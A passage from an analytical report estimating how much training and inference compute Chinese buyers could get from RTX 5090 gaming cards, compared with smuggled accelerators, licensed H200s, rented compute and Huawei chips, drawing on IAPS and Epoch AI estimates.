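That last comparison depends on the scenario. IAPS thought the baseline likely in a world where controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly work. China would then make fewer AI chips, so the same number of gaming cards would be a larger share of its compute.

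### What has changed since

The RTX 5090 is 27% faster at training than the RTX 4090 but cost 25% more at launch, so a dollar bought almost the same training speed in 2025 as in 2022. The extra 8 gigabytes of memory were the more useful gain. By contrast, NVIDIA's best accelerator more than doubled in speed between the H100 and the B200.

In large-scale training, a million RTX 5090s would replace about 159,000 H100s or 71,000 B200s. IAPS's threefold speed gap implies that they would replace 330,000 accelerators.

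IAPS's baseline buyer avoids provoking stricter controls, but the US government has also tightened its rules, with data-centre chips in mind. Buyers can still legally get RTX 5090D V2s from ordinary distributors, but since November 2026 it has been harder to ship RTX 5090s to large data centres that serve Chinese companies. The real situation is therefore somewhere between the baseline and improved-enforcement scenarios.

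IAPS expected Chinese AI chips to be about as fast as high-end gaming cards, but that estimate turned out to be too low. If Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's Horinger site are right, the average chip there has 72% of an H100's peak speed. That is 1.7 times the RTX 5090's highest 8-bit rate and 3.4 times the rate it would usually reach in training.

Chinese output is harder to estimate. Public American estimates put Huawei's 2025 production at a few hundred thousand advanced AI chips, according to Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025). If Huawei made 300,000 chips like those at Horinger, their combined speed would be 216,000 H100-equivalents. The middle-case stockpiler's 96,000 cards a year would come to 19% of that on paper, or 9% at training rates. This is fairly consistent with IAPS's "fifth or less", but the high case is not, since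 the cards reach 35% even at training rates. However, Huawei isn't China's only chipmaker, and its 2025 output is a low baseline for a forecast that runs to 2035.

Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months before, although many people had expected it to need far more than any earlier model. In five years, the middle-case buyer would have 480,000 cards. At 30% utilisation, these cards could perform 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, which may well be enough for a training run the size of GPT-5's. So IAPS's five-year forecast looks achievable, partly because the target was smaller than expected. The forecast has also become less impressive, because a buyer who started in 2026 would not match a 2025 model's compute until 2031.

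### Half a million RTX 5090s

If a Chinese buyer acquired 500,000 RTX 5090s, they would cost $1 billion at the launch price and fill 62,500 eight-card servers. Collecting them would take just over five years in the middle case and about 17 months in the high case. How many H100-equivalents they add up to depends on what that unit measures.

| Measure | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Highest dense 8-bit speed, as Epoch AI counts | 212,000 |
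| Training speed with 32-bit totals | 106,000 |
| Useful training work at 30% utilisation (H100s at 40%) | 79,000 |
| Useful training work at 15% utilisation (H100s at 40%) | 40,000 |

NVIDIA's cap on the Tensor Cores causes the first halving. Cluster losses then remove a quarter of what remains, or nearly two thirds if the cluster performs badly. A news story that converted the cards at peak 8-bit speed would overstate their value for large-scale training by a factor of 2.7 to 5.3.

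At 30% utilisation, half a million gaming cards could repeat GPT-4's training in about a week and finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 37 days. Anthropic reportedly kept most of its 2026 models within 10²⁶ FLOP, so the cards could in principle train a very good model by the standards of 2026.

The cluster would have about 5,000 times as many cards as the one that trained Puro-2B. Ten separate clusters of 50,000 cards are more plausible, and each would need a year to do 10²⁶ FLOP at the same utilisation. A laboratory could do useful research that way, but the model would be out of date by the time it was finished.

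### Smuggled accelerators

The obvious alternative to gaming cards is smuggled accelerators. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which was about a third of China's total AI compute at the end of 2025 and about as much as xAI had at the time.

Epoch AI estimated the quantity of smuggled compute in two ways. One starts with known cases of diversion. Indictments and news investigations allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated claims and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that authorities and journalists had found about 25% of all smuggling, with a wide range around that figure. This assumption was based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The method gave a median of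 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The other method starts from the market inside China and multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, the analysts assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. They then added chips that buyers import without a dealer, which gave a median estimate of 700,000 chips.

| Epoch AI's method | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
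|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI averaged random draws from both simulations, giving more weight to diversion. The combined range is narrower than either original range, and its lower end is higher than both of theirs. Narrowing the range this way assumes that the two methods are independent, but they share five cases and both depend heavily on what journalists found, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the combined range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

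CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI gives CNAS's central estimate as about 140,000, close to the 169,000 from its own model. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI based its resale method on CNAS's.

Epoch AI seems to have left out gaming cards even where they were involved, since it lists the ALX Solutions case as about 1,600 H100s and no RTX 4090s. Including them would probably not change the result much, because even 20,000 smuggled RTX 4090s would add only 1% to the median, measured by peak 8-bit speed.

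One box with eight H100s does as much large-scale training as about 50 RTX 5090s. Smugglers would therefore rather carry H100s, unless gaming cards are much easier to buy without attracting questions.

### Licensed H200s

For most of 2026, some Chinese companies could buy H200s legally. Under the January policy, exports to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers. In its later brief on the H200, IAPS estimated that this would allow about 890,000 chips. An independent laboratory also had to test the chips in the United States, and, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), chips that passed through the country on their way to China were subject to a 25% tariff.

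Far fewer chips reached their buyers. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that the US government had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but that China restricted imports because it wants to depend less on American technology. Around 600,000 H200s were reportedly being held in Hong Kong in November, pending permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

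On 17 November 2026, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H100 and H200 generation to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. NVIDIA had sold $2.4 billion of these products there in the previous quarter, or 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. If they were all H200s, that quarter's sales provided as much useful training compute as the entire stockpile of 500,000 RTX 5090s.

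The Hong Kong figure is harder to reconcile with NVIDIA's accounts. At the same price, 600,000 H200s would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the quarter's sales. Either NVIDIA sold most of them earlier, it had not yet booked the sales, or the reported number is too high.

The end of H200 shipments probably has only a small effect on Chinese laboratories' demand for gaming cards, because Beijing was already blocking most of the H200s. A government that refuses H200s to protect its own chipmakers is unlikely to encourage a national project built on RTX 5090s. If it became desperate for compute, it could first let in the chips in Hong Kong, which would provide as much training compute as about 3.8 million RTX 5090s.

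### Rented compute and Chinese chips

Chinese companies can also rent accelerators in other countries. This used to be largely legal, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its smuggling estimate, but the November rule now targets it. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

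The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost NVIDIA between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The largest smuggling case in Epoch AI's list works out at about $17,700 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the lost revenue would buy between 2.5 and 3.5 million H100-equivalents, which gives a rough idea of the size of this market.

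The rule also affects non-Chinese buyers in several countries, so only part of that compute would have gone to Chinese customers. But even a tenth of the lower figure would exceed the nominal compute of the 500,000 gaming cards. Kress expects no effect on NVIDIA's total revenue, because other customers are waiting for the same chips.

The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published parameters of leading Chinese models, which suggest that developers trained them on NVIDIA's Blackwell hardware. The patterns presumably can't show whether a laboratory rented or smuggled the chips. Gaming cards like the RTX 5090 are also Blackwell chips, so in principle they could leave similar traces. However, news reports and US officials had already claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were training on banned Blackwell chips, and accelerators are a much more likely explanation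 for large models.

If renting becomes harder, Chinese chips are the natural replacement. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch up with NVIDIA, but Huawei's chips only have to beat the RTX 5090 to be a better choice than gaming cards, and at Horinger they already do. Their main disadvantage is software, because programs written for CUDA have to be adapted before they run on Huawei chips.

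The table puts the routes side by side by peak 8-bit speed, the measure most favourable to gaming cards.

| Source of compute | Size | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical stockpile | 500,000 RTX 5090s | 212,000 |
| Huawei's 2025 output | 300,000 chips (assumed) | 216,000 |
| H200s reported in Hong Kong | 600,000 chips | 600,000 |
| Smuggled accelerators, to end of 2025 | about 466,000 chips | 660,000 |
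| Sales at risk from the November rule, one year | $44 billion to $62 billion | 2.5 to 3.5 million |

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Half a million RTX 5090s would nominally have increased this total by 11%, but the increase in useful training compute would have been rather smaller.

### When a buyer would choose gaming cards

Gaming cards become attractive to a large laboratory only if most of its better options fail together. That would take effective action against smuggling, real enforcement of the remote-access rule, continued limits on H200 imports and disappointing output from Huawei. Each is plausible, but all four together seem unlikely. Even then, the laboratory would need about 63,000 RTX 5090s to replace a single order of 10,000 H200s, or eight months of purchases in the middle case.

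Black-market prices for accelerators strengthen the case for gaming cards. Two broker deals in Epoch AI's list work out to about $50,000 per accelerator, well above the $30,000 assumed earlier for an H100. At the higher price, the same large-scale training would cost about a third less over five years on gaming cards bought at their launch price, but the Puro-2B team's higher hardware costs would more than cancel that saving. A listed company, or one with American customers, may care more about legal status than price, and it can buy RTX 5090D V2s without dealing with smugglers.

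By contrast, a small buyer such as a university group that wants 16 cards can't easily rent a Huawei cluster or get an allocation of H200s, and brokers will give it little attention. But it can buy gaming cards from a shop, run CUDA programs on them the same day and sell them second-hand when the project ends. The evidence of diversion fits this pattern, since most documented university purchases are small.

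Gaming cards can also be attractive to a company that needs more computing power quickly. If its chatbot suddenly has to serve twice as many users, it can add servers of gaming cards in days.

### What the cards could do below the frontier

Repeating GPT-4's training is the most ambitious of the realistic uses. It would take 41,000 RTX 5090s running for 90 days. The middle-case stockpiler could buy that many cards in about five months, but the cluster would be far larger than any publicly known gaming cluster. The resulting model would probably be better than GPT-4, because developers have learned to get more out of the same compute since 2023. But free Chinese models already surpass GPT-4, so few buyers would have a reason to spend the money unless they wanted practice or a model trained entirely on their own data.

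Fine-tuning needs much less hardware. If eight RTX 4090s are twice as fast as the four that Schultheis and Alistarh tested, an eight-card server could fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of, say, medical or legal text in about four hours. Half a million cards would be enough for 62,500 such servers, probably more than all of China's universities could keep in use.

A large stockpile would be most useful for running trained models. A 32-billion-parameter model stored in 4-bit numbers takes up 16 gigabytes, so it fits on one RTX 5090. The card has to read all 16 gigabytes to produce each token, and its memory bandwidth allows 112 reads a second. Each read can produce a token for 20 users at once. In principle, 500,000 cards could serve 10 million people at once at 112 tokens per second each, much faster than people read. Real speeds would be lower, partly because the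 card also has to read each user's conversation, but even a quarter of that speed would support a very large service.

Models too big for one card are harder to run, but Doubleword's *Chasing Cheap Tokens* describes running them across several RTX 5090s with pipeline parallelism. Many requests move through the cards at the same time, which keeps every card busy but makes each answer slower. The company claims that this halves the cost per token compared with H100s, but it sells this kind of service, so its figure needs independent checking. The method suits work that can wait, such as summarising a million documents overnight or producing text to train another model. It is less suitable for chatbots, because their users expect immediate replies.

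Military work can require very few cards. Five RTX 5090s would match the peak speed of the US Air Force's Condor cluster. The Chinese procurement records that C4ADS and Burgiss examined suggest that defence-linked buyers want gaming cards in quantities of tens or perhaps hundreds, but don't connect the cards to a particular weapon.

IAPS argued in its H200 brief that nobody can feasibly control who ends up using the chips or for what, so sales to China would also help prohibited military users. The argument is stronger for gaming cards, which anyone can buy in a shop. Better enforcement might cut a stockpile from a million cards to 300,000, which would matter for a large training run but would not stop a military laboratory from getting the 50 cards it needs.
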